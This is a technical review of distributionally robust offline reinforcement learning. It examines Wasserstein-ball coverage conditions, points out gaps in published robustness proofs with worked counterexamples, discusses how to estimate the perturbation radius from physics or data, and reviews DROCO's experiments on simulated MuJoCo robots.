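Proposition 4.5 covers a perturbed environment with dynamics P'. If the coverage condition holds and P'(·|s,a) is within Wasserstein distance c of P_tar(·|s,a), then the learned policy's value in this environment satisfies V'(s) ≥ V̂(s) for every starting state s in the source data, where V̂ is the learned value. The threshold c is the largest radius for which U_c(s'_tar) fits inside U_ε(s'_src) for every source transition and every next state s'_tar that the target can produce from the same state and action.

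The proof runs as follows:

1. The learned value satisfies V̂(s) = r(s,a) + γ E inf over x in U_ε(s') of V̂(x), where a is the policy's action and s' follows P_src(·|s,a).
2. Each set U_c(s'_tar) lies inside the corresponding sets U_ε(s'_src), and a smaller set cannot have a lower infimum. The average over P_tar of the worst value in U_c is therefore at least the average over P_src of the worst value in U_ε.
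3. Replacing P_tar by P' moves each next state by at most c, so the average of V̂ under P' is at least the average over P_tar of the worst value in U_c.
4. Together these steps show that one ordinary Bellman update of V̂ under P' gives at least V̂.
5. As with the robust Bellman equation, a function that one update does not lower at any state is a valid lower bound, so V' ≥ V̂.

Step 2 is sound. The trouble lies in steps 1 and 3, and in the set of states to which step 5 applies.

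### How much change the threshold allows

In a normed space, where the distance between two states is the length of their difference, a ball of radius c fits inside a ball of radius ε exactly when c plus the distance between their centres is at most ε. So

c = ε − D,

where D is the largest distance between a recorded source next state and a next state that the target can produce from the same state and action. In the following examples the source always moves to 0 and ε = 0.05.

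| Next state in the target | Largest distance D | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 with noise of up to ±0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 with noise of up to ±0.04 | 0.07 | none, because coverage fails |
| 0.03 with Gaussian noise | infinite | none for any finite ε |

Gaussian noise violates the condition at any standard deviation because its support is the whole real line. A small correction can sometimes replace the condition. If at most a fraction q of the target's outcomes fall outside the state-perturbation set, each such outcome can raise the learned value above the target's by at most the range of V, so the total overestimate is at most γq/(1 − γ) times that range. Subtracting this amount from the learned value restores a lower bound. With γ = 0.99 and a range of 100, the correction is 0.31 for a standard deviation of 0.005, where q is about 1 in 31,600. For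 a standard deviation of 0.01, q is 2.3% and the correction exceeds 200, which makes the bound uninformative.

The condition can also fail because of noise that source and target share, since D compares every source outcome with every target outcome. Suppose the two environments are identical, so the maximum-displacement distance between their kernels is 0, and both add noise of up to ±0.03. A recorded next state of 0.03 is then 0.06 from the possible next state −0.03, so coverage fails at ε = 0.05 even though the source log is as good as data collected in the target.

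Raising ε raises c but lowers V̂, a trade-off that Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. Target next states lie within D of the source's, so the one-step gap in Proposition 4.4 is at most (ε + D)K, which equals (2D + c)K. With D = 0.03, c = 0.02, K = 10 and γ = 0.99, the total gap is at most 79.2. Of this, 59.4 comes from D alone and would remain if c were 0. If the target's value function were known and had the same Lipschitz constant, subtracting 19.8 from it would cover a change of 0.02, by the Lipschitz bound. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from learning in the wrong environment rather than from protecting against wear.

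### Assumptions hidden in the proof

Step 3 is valid if c limits the maximum-displacement distance W∞, but the proposition limits W1, which allows rare long jumps. The step fails in the reset example with γ = 0.9 when the source always moves to 0 and the target always moves to 0.03. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.02. Every state in U_ε(0) earns a reward of 1, so V̂(0) = 10. A perturbed kernel that moves 2% of the probability from 0.03 to 1.03, where the reward is 0, is within W1 distance 0.02 of the target. The policy's value is then 1 + 9 × 0.98 = 9.82, which is below the claimed lower bound of 10. If the reward stayed at 0 forever after a jump and γ were 0.99, the value would be 33.6, compared with a learned value of 100.

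Replacing W1 with W∞ makes this step valid. Keeping W1 requires subtracting a further loss, and if V̂ has Lipschitz constant K, then γKc/(1 − γ) is enough. In the reset example K = 2, so the corrected guarantee is 10 − 0.36 = 9.64.

Half of every training batch consists of target transitions, which the algorithm updates without pessimism, but Step 1 treats every update as a source update. At a state that appears only in the target data, V̂ includes no margin for P'. The value of a policy that starts in the source data and then visits only such states can fall below V̂ by nearly γKc/(1 − γ), or 19.8 with the numbers above, which is the loss that the Lipschitz bound allows without any pessimism. Where the same state and action occur equally often in both batches, a squared-error fit averages the two updates and loses half of the margin.

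A more basic problem is that the data may not include every state the policy reaches. Step 5 uses the inequality at every state that the policy can reach under P', but the updates and the coverage condition concern only recorded states. Suppose the source log contains a single transition, from 0 back to 0 with a reward of 1. In the target, the same action leads to 0.03, and the robot falls from there. Coverage holds for ε = 0.05, because 0.03 is within 0.05 of 0. A neural network trained only on data from an upright robot may assign a value of 100 to every nearby state, including 0.03, and then V̂(0) is also 100. If the robot earns 1 at 0, 1 at 0.03 and nothing after its fall, its true value at γ = 0.99 is 1.99, so the guarantee fails even when the target is not perturbed.

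Something similar can happen in the paper's experiments. One source environment restricts the back thigh joint of a simulated two-legged runner to 1% of its normal range. A log from that robot contains almost no states with the thigh bent, but the target robot can bend it freely.

To be correct, the proposition must assume that the policy cannot leave some set of states under P' and that V̂ is no higher than its own pessimistic update at every state in that set. If V̂ exceeds that update by at most b, the same proof gives the weaker bound V' ≥ V̂ − b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.1 lowers the bound by 10.

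### Coverage without target data

The coverage condition concerns how the target environment would respond to each state-action pair in the source log. In a continuous state space, hardly any of these pairs appear in the target log, and if most did, there would be little need for the source. Even repeated trials of a pair could only refute coverage, not confirm it, because an outcome with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 50 trials 61% of the time.

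Target transitions from nearby states could help if the support of P_tar moved by at most p for each unit of change in the state and action. A target transition recorded at a distance h would then locate the unknown support to within ph. But no useful p exists near the edge of a stair. The threshold c is even harder to determine because it depends on the least favourable pair in the whole source log, so a single pair with an unknown outcome leaves c unknown.

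### An ensemble in place of a radius

Qiao and colleagues note that a fixed ε becomes too conservative if the source is far from the target. Their algorithm, DROCO, therefore trains seven neural networks on the target data instead of searching U_ε(s'). Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution of next states. For each source transition, DROCO draws one next state from each network and uses the lowest of the seven states' values.

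This moves the search to where the target is likely to go, so good models avoid the penalty from D, but they also remove the margin for wear. If the target is deterministic and the models are perfect, all seven predictions coincide and the update is the ordinary one for the target, which corresponds to c = 0. Any remaining protection comes from the models' errors and spread, which were not chosen to cover wear. If the target is random, the draws can miss rare outcomes. Seven draws from a perfect model have about a 93% chance of missing an outcome whose probability is 1%.

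The paper concedes that the ensemble cannot cover the target's support, and it offers Proposition 4.6 as a limit on the damage. Suppose the total variation distance between the models and the target is at most τ, with τ below 1/2, at every state and action. Then the lowest of N predicted values exceeds the average value of the target's next state by at most

(1 − (1 − 2τ)^N) r_max/(1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof gives each draw a probability of at most 2τ of falling outside the target's support, and charges the maximum value whenever any of the N draws does so.

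The proposition can only hold on average over the draws. For example, if a perfect model assigns a 1% probability to a fall and all seven draws are upright, the lowest predicted value is above the target's average even though τ = 0.

The bound is loose when applied to the average. It grows with N, even though adding a model cannot raise the minimum. For τ = 0.05, N = 7, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows an overestimate of 52. A simpler argument gives 10 for any N, because the lowest of several predictions is on average no higher than one of them alone, and the average value of one prediction differs from the target's by at most τ times the range of V (200 here). Both figures apply to a single update, and repeated updates can multiply them by 99. Keeping the accumulated error below 2 would require a τ of about 0.0001.

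The assumption also fails completely for deterministic simulators such as those in the paper's experiments. A Gaussian model gives zero probability to any single state, including the next state that actually occurs, so its total variation distance from the simulator is 1 however narrow the Gaussian is. A bound on the models' Wasserstein error would suit this case better. If that error is at most w, then by duality the average overestimate in one update is at most Kw. With K = 10 and w = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 per update, or 9.9 after accumulation. Qiao and colleagues raise a different concern, that models trained on so little target data tend to overfit.

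They therefore add an adjustable penalty. If m is the lowest predicted value and s' is the recorded source next state, the update becomes

r + γ[ V(s') − β(V(s') − m) ].

Setting β = 1 gives the lowest prediction. A smaller β gives some weight to the value of the source's next state, which the target may be unable to reach. If that state is worth 100 and every state the target can reach is worth 50, β = 0.5 gives 75.

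Raising β above 1 is meant to add caution, but it does so only when the source's next state is worth more than m. If the source's next state is worth 40 and m is 50, β = 1.2 gives 52, which is higher than both. Values above 1 also undermine the convergence proof, because the update may no longer be a contraction. Changing V by up to 1 at each state can change the update by up to γ(2β − 1), which is 1.39 for β = 1.2 and γ = 0.99.

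For source transitions, the algorithm also replaces squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once an error passes a threshold. This limits the influence of both badly estimated values and rare disasters. Suppose 99% of the updates for some state and action equal 100 and 1% equal 0. Minimizing squared error gives their average, 99. Minimizing the Huber loss with a threshold of 30, one of the values the paper suggests trying first, gives 99.7.

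### Coverage by density ratios

The coverage condition says where next states may land, but not which states and actions the policy will visit. Much of the theory of offline learning does the opposite, and requires the policy's visits to any state and action to exceed their share of the data by at most a fixed factor. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, combine such a requirement with the Wasserstein distance. Let P̂ be a simulator learned from real data and P the real kernel. Let d_π(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s in the real environment, and let d_data(s,a) be the probability of that pair in the data. If d_π(s,a) ≤ κ d_data(s,a) for every policy under consideration, then the value of each such policy differs between P and P̂ by at most

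γLκ × (average of W1(P,P̂) over the data),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's value in the simulator.

The result follows from the bound that averages W1 over visited states, with the discounted visits replaced by κ times the data distribution. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so κ is at least 100 when γ = 0.99. If one state-action pair accounts for 10% of the visits but only 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 10,000. With L = 10, the average error over the data would then have to be below about 0.0001 to bring the bound below 10. If the data lack a pair that the policy visits, no finite κ exists, and Dann and colleagues call the guarantee void. Their condition rules out the missing states that Proposition 4.5 does not account for.

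The printed corollary requires only that the average value of the next state be Lipschitz, but its proof uses the Lipschitz constant of the value function. The printed condition is too weak. For example, suppose the reward is 1 up to a distance of 0.5 from 0 and 0 beyond, the simulator always moves to 0, and the real system always moves to 0.6. The average value of the simulator's next state is the same everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and the printed bound on the difference in value is 0. But with γ = 0.9, the value at 0 is 10 in the simulator and 1 in the real system.

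Density ratios are also a strict test of coverage in continuous spaces. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy visits a single sequence of states. A smooth data distribution assigns each of those states zero probability, so κ is infinite even if the data contain states very close to them. The ratio ignores distance, as total variation does, while a state-perturbation set allows small displacements.

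Dann and colleagues respond by choosing which data to collect. They prove that the largest difference in value is at most γL times the best return in a modified problem, where an agent acts in the real environment and its reward is the simulator's one-step Wasserstein error. An agent trained on this problem seeks out the states where the simulator is wrong. This training requires trials in the real environment, so it isn't possible when learning from a fixed dataset.

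### Partial coverage when the dynamics can change

When the dynamics change, the policy visits different states, so a ratio computed for the old environment no longer applies. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) accounts for this in its coverage condition, for finitely many states and a KL ball around the kernel that produced the data. Its coefficient is the largest ratio, over every kernel in the ball, between how often the best robust policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. The paper caps the policy's visit frequency at 1/S, where S is the number of states, to keep heavily visited states from dominating. The literature calls this coverage partial because the data may omit any pair that this one policy never visits under any kernel in the ball.

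Shi and Chi also handle missing data in a way that Proposition 4.5 requires. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value estimate, and the penalty grows as the number of records for a state and action falls. Where there are no records, the penalty equals the largest possible value, so the estimate drops to zero, the lowest value possible with their rewards. A neural network's estimate at an unrecorded state is not lowered in this way.

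Their coverage condition would be much more demanding with a W1 ball. A KL ball adds no new next states, so its kernels change only how often the policy visits each state. Any W1 ball allows a small chance of jumping to any state. The data would then have to cover every state and the action the policy takes there, so coverage could be partial only over actions.

*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the ball to represent uncertainty about the present environment, not a later change in it. The ball's radius for each recorded state and action shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. The ball contains the true kernel with high probability, and when it does, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's value in the environment that produced the data. The method needs data on the states and actions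 that an optimal policy visits, but not on all those that other policies might visit.

Panaganti and colleagues tested robust value iteration on FrozenLake, a slippery grid with 16 states, using data from a policy that mixed optimal and random actions. Ordinary value iteration had not converged with 100,000 samples, while the robust version found the optimal policy with about 4,000. Their Wasserstein ball sets the distance between any two different states to 1, so it is equivalent to a total variation ball. To also protect against wear, one would add the radius for wear to the radius for missing data.

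Other methods restrict the data or the actions. BOSA, an earlier method that Qiao and colleagues describe, uses a source transition to fit values only if its next state has enough probability density under a model of the target. It also limits the policy to actions that are likely enough under the data. This screening of transitions avoids the drawbacks of a large ε, but it provides no margin for P'. A familiar action also does not guarantee a familiar next state, because a worn joint can turn the same command into a different movement.

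### Steering a policy back to recorded states

A policy can also learn to return when it leaves the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways a policy can leave: it takes an unreliable action, the environment's randomness carries it out, or a disturbance such as wind does. Ordinary offline training does not teach the policy what to do in these states, so small deviations can grow.

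SCAS adds Gaussian noise to a recorded state s and uses a learned model to predict the next state under the policy's action. It then penalises the squared distance between this prediction and the state s' that followed s in the data. The penalty is weighted by exp(α(V(s') − V(s))), where α is adjustable, so transitions to states of higher value count for more. Two earlier methods, SDC and OSR, return the policy to recorded states without preferring the valuable ones. SDC matches the whole distribution of next states, and OSR constrains the action with a model that infers actions from pairs of successive states.

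Mao and colleagues also prove that, at recorded states, the policy that best satisfies an idealised form of the penalty uses only recorded actions. They plotted 50,000 states visited by each trained policy in a simulated running task. The SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within the region covered by the data, whereas policies trained with two standard methods often left it for states of very low value.

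Returning to states covered by the data reduces the time a policy spends in states where its learned value is a guess, but it does not produce a lower bound. The model that predicts the way back was learned from data recorded before the dynamics changed, so a worn joint may deliver only part of the planned correction. A guarantee would require proof that the correction still outweighs the disturbance under P'. For the point on a line whose controller gives a next state of 0.9s, a push of at most 0.02 per step can never carry the point more than 0.2 from its start at 0, so data covering that interval would cover every state it can visit. If wear cuts the controller's pull to 60%, the next state is 0.94s and the same push can carry the point almost 0.33 away, so the data have to extend that far.

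## Where the Wasserstein radius comes from

Every bound so far takes the kernel radius δ as given. An engineer can calculate δ from the physics if the change has a known form, such as extra mass or lower friction. Recorded transitions can also bound δ, but only for the environment they came from.

### From a physical parameter

Suppose the next state is f(s,a,θ), where θ is a physical parameter such as mass. If f changes by at most L_θ per unit of θ, then changing θ to θ' moves every next state by at most L_θ|θ' − θ|, so this distance is a valid radius δ. If any random noise keeps the same distribution, δ bounds W∞ as well as W1, so the state-perturbation value with radius δ is also a valid lower bound.

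A simulated cart has a mass of 10 kg and a motor that pushes with up to 50 N in steps of 0.02 s. A full push adds 0.02 × 50/10 = 0.1 m/s to the cart's velocity. If the real cart carries an extra 1 kg, the same push adds only 0.0909 m/s. After one step, the velocities differ by 0.0091 m/s and the positions by 0.00009 m. If the distance between states is the sum of these two differences, the radius δ is 0.0092. With L = 10 and γ = 0.99, the Lipschitz bound on the loss is 9.1.

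Friction works the same way. If a sliding cart's coefficient of friction drops from 0.5 to 0.4, its velocity after one step changes by at most 0.02 × 9.81 × 0.1 = 0.0196 m/s, whatever its mass, so δ is about 0.02.

These figures depend on the step length. Halving it to 0.01 s roughly halves δ, but the policy then takes twice as many steps per second, so the bound on the total loss hardly changes.

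Contact can make δ much larger. Suppose the cart approaches a wall at 1 m/s and bounces back at the same speed. If the light cart reaches the wall within a step and the loaded one does not, their velocities differ by about 2 m/s. This happens only from starting positions in a band less than 0.1 mm wide, but δ has to hold at every state, so it rises from 0.0092 to about 2.

### From a change in the noise

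Sometimes the distribution of the noise changes instead of the parameter. As in the noise-robust model, if the next state f(s,a,w) changes by at most L_w per unit change in the noise w, then changing the distribution of w from μ to ν moves the kernel by at most L_w × W1(μ,ν). Zhou and colleagues prove this by duality. If g has Lipschitz constant 1, then g(f(s,a,w)) also changes by at most L_w per unit change in w, so its averages under μ and ν differ by at most L_w × W1(μ,ν).

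For example, suppose random gusts push the cart with a normally distributed force of mean 0. If the standard deviation grows from 5 N to 8 N, then W1(μ,ν) = 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 N. Each newton changes the next state by 0.00202, so δ = 0.0048. W∞ is infinite here because larger gusts grow by more, without limit, so no state-perturbation set of finite radius covers this change.

The first performance bound that Zhou and colleagues derive from this lemma contains a misprint. It uses the Lipschitz constant of f in the state instead of the constant in the noise, which is the one the lemma gives. For example, if the next state is a × w regardless of the current state, the printed bound on the loss is 0, even though a policy designed for w = 1 sends the system to the wrong side when w is really −1.

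A robot with incomplete sensors acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) bounds the distance between two belief kernels. A small W1 distance between the physical kernels makes this bound small only if the distribution of sensor readings changes smoothly with the state in total variation. A contact switch that flips at an exact height violates this condition. Without this condition, the bound depends on the total variation distance between the physical kernels, which is 1 for two deterministic simulators that disagree even slightly.

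### Units and norms

Measuring the cart's position in millimetres instead of metres raises δ from 0.0092 to 0.1, because the position error is now 0.09 units. The Lipschitz constant L may not fall enough to compensate. If the value changes by at most 10 per metre and 10 per m/s, then L = 10 in the original units and Lδ = 0.092. In millimetres, the value changes by at most 0.01 per unit of position but 10 per unit of velocity, so L stays at 10 and Lδ rises to 1.0. Multiplying every coordinate by the same factor would leave Lδ unchanged, because L would fall in proportion as δ rose.

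A good distance weights each coordinate by how much it affects the value. Weighting both coordinates of the cart by 10 gives L = 1 and δ = 0.092. But choosing the weights this way requires the value function, which depends on the policy, so each policy would have its own distance and δ.

The radius also depends on the norm, especially in high dimensions. If each of 17 coordinates is off by 0.01, the distance is 0.17 in the L1 norm, 0.041 in the Euclidean norm and 0.01 in the max norm. Two papers' radii are therefore comparable only if they use the same units, norm and time step.

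### How many samples a distribution needs

When the form of the dynamics is unknown, δ has to come from data. Suppose we take one action from one state n times and record the next states. The empirical distribution gives each recorded state probability 1/n. Its expected W1 distance from the true distribution shrinks as n^(−1/2) in one dimension, but in general only as n^(−1/d) in d > 2 dimensions.

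The reason is that n points leave most of a high-dimensional space empty. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a unit cube, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Small cubes with sides of length (2n)^(−1/d), centered on the n records, fill at most half of the volume. At least half of the probability therefore lies outside them and has to move at least half a side to reach a record, so W1 is at least ¼(2n)^(−1/d). With a million records, this lower bound is 0.002 for d = 3 and 0.11 for d = 17, the number of coordinates in the standard simulated two-legged runner.

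The table shows n^(−1/d), which leaves out the constant factor.

| Records n | d = 3 | d = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.30 |

Halving the error takes 8 times as many records when d = 3 and 131,072 times as many when d = 17. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 records when d = 3 and 10^17 when d = 17.

Estimation is easier when the noise is small or f is known. The error is proportional to the spread of the distribution, so a deterministic system needs only one record. If f is known and only the noise distribution is unknown, d is the dimension of the noise instead of the state. For a robot with 17 coordinates and a three-dimensional disturbance, the error then shrinks at the rate for d = 3 instead of d = 17. If the noise can also be computed from each transition, the engineer can pool records from all states and actions.

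### Comparing one value function

Estimating W1 requires ruling out a large difference in averages for every function with Lipschitz constant 1, but the loss of a fixed policy depends on only one function, its value V in the training environment. Suppose V ranges from 0 to 100 on the cube above and has Lipschitz constant L = 100. With a million records, the average of V has a standard error of at most 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05 in any dimension. In 17 dimensions, the bound Lδ on the same error would be at least 10.7.

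This shortcut works only if V is fixed before anyone collects the records. If the choice of V depends on the same records, V's average over them may be too high. A W1 bound doesn't have this restriction because it holds for every Lipschitz function at once, including one chosen after seeing the records.

Zhou and colleagues obtain the n^(−1/2) rate simultaneously for all states and actions when f is known and the noise is estimated. They compare averages of the optimal value in the true environment, which is unknown but does not depend on the sample. The state and action sets must be bounded, and f must be Lipschitz in state and action.

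However, the constant in their bound is large. For costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound's leading term is 990,000/√n times a factor that depends on the size and dimension of those sets. No policy can lose more than 100, so if that factor is 1, the bound is uninformative until n exceeds about 98 million.

Another way to reach the rate n^(−1/2) is to assume that the noise distribution belongs to a family with a few parameters. If the gusts on the cart follow a normal distribution with mean 0, only their standard deviation is unknown. A thousand observed gusts determine a standard deviation of 5 N to within about 0.11 N, and this error contributes about 0.0002 to δ. The estimate is reliable only if the assumed family fits the true distribution well, and a normal distribution fitted to ordinary days may greatly understate the gusts in storms.

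### One record for each state and action

In a continuous space, a log typically contains one next state for each state-action pair, and no amount of such data determines a separate distribution for every pair. Estimating δ therefore requires assuming that nearby pairs have similar next states.

Zhou and colleagues divide the state space into bins and treat all records from the same bin and action as repetitions. If moving a distance x changes the next-state distribution by at most L_P x in W1, then a bin of width b introduces a W1 error of at most (1 + L_P)b. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer records in each. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 contains 1,000 bins of width 0.1 when d = 3 and 10^17 when d = 17. With ten actions, collecting 100 records for each bin and action would take a million records when d = 3 and 10^20 when d = 17.

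These counts hold only if someone can restart the system in any bin. In the analysis, the number of records needed grows roughly as the number of bins to the power 1 + 2/d with restarts, and to the power 2 + 2/d for a single uninterrupted run. With 1,000 bins in three dimensions, the single run needs about 1,000 times as many records, before counting the actions.

Fitting a smooth function can take far fewer records. If the next state is r(s,a) plus noise, an engineer can estimate r by regression and treat the residuals as samples of the noise. Zhou and colleagues show that the loss then depends on the largest error of the fitted r over all states and actions. This error can be large even when the average error on test data is small. It is likely to occur where records are scarce or where r jumps, such as at the edge of a stair.

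### An average instead of a maximum

Abdullah and colleagues limit the average error rather than the largest. They first limit the squared W2 distance at every state and action, which means infinitely many constraints in a continuous space. They then replace those constraints with a single limit on the average squared distance over the states and actions visited by a policy that acts at random in the training simulator.

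The cart's collision with the wall raises the average W1 distance much less than it raises the uniform δ. If the cart's positions are spread evenly over one metre, fewer than one in 10,000 lie in the band where the velocities differ by 2 m/s. The band therefore adds less than 0.0002 to the average, although it raises the uniform δ to 2.

But an average can also hide a change that matters. If the limit on the average squared distance is 0.01, W2 can equal 1 for 1% of the states and actions. Data from random actions also cover different states and actions from those the policy visits. A robot that moves its joints at random soon falls over, so its records contain little information about a change that appears only when it runs. Even for the cart, the extra kilogram causes a root-mean-square velocity error of 0.0052 m/s under random forces between −50 and 50 N, but 0.0091 m/s under a policy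 that always pushes at full force. The Lipschitz bound can use an average, but only over the states and actions that the policy visits in the perturbed environment.

Abdullah and colleagues first represented the perturbed dynamics with a neural network, but this produced physically impossible changes, such as a pole whose angle changed while its angular velocity did not. They therefore vary only the simulator's own parameters and, as a further approximation, replace the average squared distance with a quadratic function of the change in those parameters. This is accurate only for small changes. If the cart's mass falls from 10 kg to 5 kg, the approximation gives a velocity difference of 0.05 m/s at full force, but the true difference is 0.1 m/s. The permitted set can therefore include carts that exceed the stated limit.

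### Guarantees for balls built from data

A sampling rate becomes a guarantee when the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, does this for a system with known f and unknown noise. The ball is centred on the empirical distribution of N recorded noise values. For W1, noise of dimension d above 2 and large enough N, its radius is

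[log(c₁/α)/(c₂N)]^(1/d),

where α is the permitted probability of failure. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the noise, whose large values must be exponentially rare. With probability at least 1 − α over the recorded data, the policy's true value is then at least its worst-case value over the ball, at every starting state. (Yang works with costs, so the inequality there points the other way.)

The confidence level does not fall as the number of steps grows, because the same noise distribution acts at every step and the ball only has to contain that one distribution. If it does, the argument for the robust Bellman equation covers all later steps and every policy, including one trained on the same records. With separate balls for 10,000 state-action pairs, every ball would have to contain its true distribution at once. One simple way to ensure this with 95% confidence is to allow each ball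 a failure probability of 0.05/10,000.

The constants are hard to calculate and usually make the ball much larger than necessary, so Yang suggests choosing the radius by resampling the data or by cross-validation. A radius chosen this way can be more useful, but the theorem no longer guarantees its confidence level.

In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Derman and Mannor (2020) assume instead that each episode has its own transition kernel, drawn from one unknown distribution, as if each run used a robot picked at random from a fleet. The ball contains distributions over entire kernels, and the guarantee applies to the policy's average value across the fleet. The radius shrinks as n^(−1/m), where m is the number of states times the number of actions. For FrozenLake, with 16 states and four actions, m is 64, so halving the radius takes about 18 quintillion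 times as much data.

Their theorem also treats the kernel estimated from each episode as the kernel actually drawn. Suppose every robot in the fleet has a 1% chance of falling at each step, γ = 0.99, and each episode records one step from upright. In 99% of episodes the robot stays up, so the estimated kernel gives it no chance of falling and the estimated value is 100. In the other 1% it falls, and the estimated value is 1. The average is 99. As more episodes of the same length accumulate, the radius shrinks to zero and the supposed lower bound approaches 99, but the true value is 50.3.

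### When the true kernel lies outside the ball

Wang, Xiong and Zou (2024), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ball need not contain the true kernel, because the worst-case value only has to lie below the true value, or nearly so. They use a smaller ball that may miss the true kernel and show that this reduces the data needed by a factor of about S/(1 − γ), where S is the number of states. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, the factor is about 100,000. Their result is for finitely many states, and the distances they use as examples are total variation and chi-square.

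The principle also applies to a Wasserstein ball. The proof that V_R is a lower bound uses only one fact about the true kernel P', that V_R ≤ T'V_R. The bound therefore holds if, for each state and each action the policy may take there, the average of V_R under P' is at least the lowest average in the ball. For example, if a robot's value does not depend on its compass heading, a fault that turns the robot sharply at every step can move the kernel far outside the ball without lowering the value.

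This condition concerns only one function, so an engineer can test it with data at the faster n^(−1/2) rate. The engineer could choose a δ, compute V_R around the simulator and compare averages of V_R on fresh records from the robot. The test would still need smoothness between recorded pairs. It would also cover only the robot as it is now, since the kernel may violate the condition after more wear.

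### Sampling error and later change

Let P̂ be a kernel estimated from records of the training environment. By the triangle inequality,

W1(P̂,P') ≤ W1(P̂,P) + W1(P,P').

More records reduce the first term, sampling error, but not the second, the change from the training environment to the perturbed one. For a cart with a sampling error of 0.002 and an extra kilogram of load, the two terms add up to 0.0112. A million more runs with the empty cart could at best reduce this to 0.0092. Yang's guarantee covers only the first term, because it requires future noise to come from the same distribution as the recorded noise. If the ball is larger than sampling error requires, the extra radius can cover some later change, but there is no way to tell from the data whether it is enough.

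The second term has to come from outside the training data, for example from a load limit, a manufacturer's tolerance or measurements of older machines. Suppose an engineer inspects 59 randomly chosen robots after a year and finds that every joint still delivers at least 80% of its command. With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of all such robots have a weaker joint, because otherwise the chance of finding none among 59 would be below 5%. The physical model then converts a joint health of 80% into δ. The resulting δ covers next year's robots only if they wear like this year's. Many algorithms tune ε by search instead of measurement. Search can find a policy that performs well, but it does not measure how far any real machine will drift.

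## What the experiments measured

Most experiments in this field train a policy on one simulated robot, alter the robot, and record how much reward the policy loses. Testing a lower bound also requires the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered dynamics, and the value the bound gives for that alteration.

Qiao and colleagues tested DROCO on four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: a two-legged runner called halfcheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. Their source logs come from altered versions of these robots. In a kinematic shift, some joints can hardly turn. The hopper's top joint, for example, keeps 0.1% of its range. In a morphology shift, some body parts change size. The logs come in four qualities, ranging from the training history of a half-trained policy to the runs of an expert one. The four robots, two shifts and four qualities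 make 32 pairs of source and target data. They trained each method on each pair for a million steps with five random seeds, and report scores normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

The experiments compared DROCO with six alternatives. IQL and CQL are standard offline algorithms, trained here on the pooled logs. BOSA and DARA are designed to learn from two datasets, and DARA lowers the reward of source transitions that look unlikely in the target. IGDF and OTDF discard the source transitions that fit the target worst.

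### An earlier method on a changed hopper

Before testing DROCO, Qiao and colleagues measured how fragile IGDF is. They trained it on expert hopper data and then restricted the robot's joints at three levels of severity. The table shows what share of its normalised score the policy lost.

| Target data used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 17.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |
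| One tenth of it | 56.2% | 77.3% | 86.5% |

An easy change of body shape gave a similar contrast, with a loss of 21.8% after training on the full dataset and 66.9% after training on a tenth of it. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on little target data overfits to the dynamics in that data. But the simulator is deterministic, so even in a small dataset, every transition follows the target's dynamics exactly. A small dataset mainly differs in covering fewer states, and a changed robot soon reaches postures outside it. These missing states may explain much of the loss.

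### Scores in the unchanged target

In the unchanged target environment, DROCO had the highest total score over the 16 pairs with kinematic shifts (1105.2, against 969.8 for OTDF) and the highest score on nine of them. With morphology shifts, DROCO's total was 1166.4 and OTDF's was 1025.1. According to the text, DROCO had nine wins there too, but the results table shows seven wins and one tie.

DROCO did clearly worse on some pairs. With kinematic shifts and expert halfcheetah data, it scored 67.4, while BOSA scored 84.3 and OTDF 79.6. On the walker with mixed medium and expert data, it scored 78.5, while IQL on the pooled logs scored 95.4. On the hopper with a morphology shift and expert data, it scored 92.5, while OTDF scored 113.2. Qiao and colleagues attribute such results to DROCO's trade-off between performance and robustness. They also report that none of the methods, including DROCO,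 achieved meaningful performance on two harder groups of tasks, AntMaze (steering the ant through a maze) and Adroit (manipulating objects with a robotic hand).

### Scores after a change in dynamics

The main robustness test uses the halfcheetah pair on which DROCO trailed BOSA and OTDF. Qiao and colleagues changed the target robot's joints or body, or applied an attack that replaces each next state with the state in its perturbation set that has the lowest learned value. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the drop in score. Most of the scores after a change are calculated from the published percentages.

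| Test environment | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged target | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Easy kinematic shift | 54.4 (19.3%) | below 39.8 (over 50%) | below 23.8 (over 50%) |
| Easy morphology shift | 39.0 (42.1%) | 29.9 (62.4%) | 10.0 (78.9%) |
| Worst next state, largest scale (0.2) | 41.9 (37.9%) | 21.0 (73.6%) | 7.6 (84.0%) |

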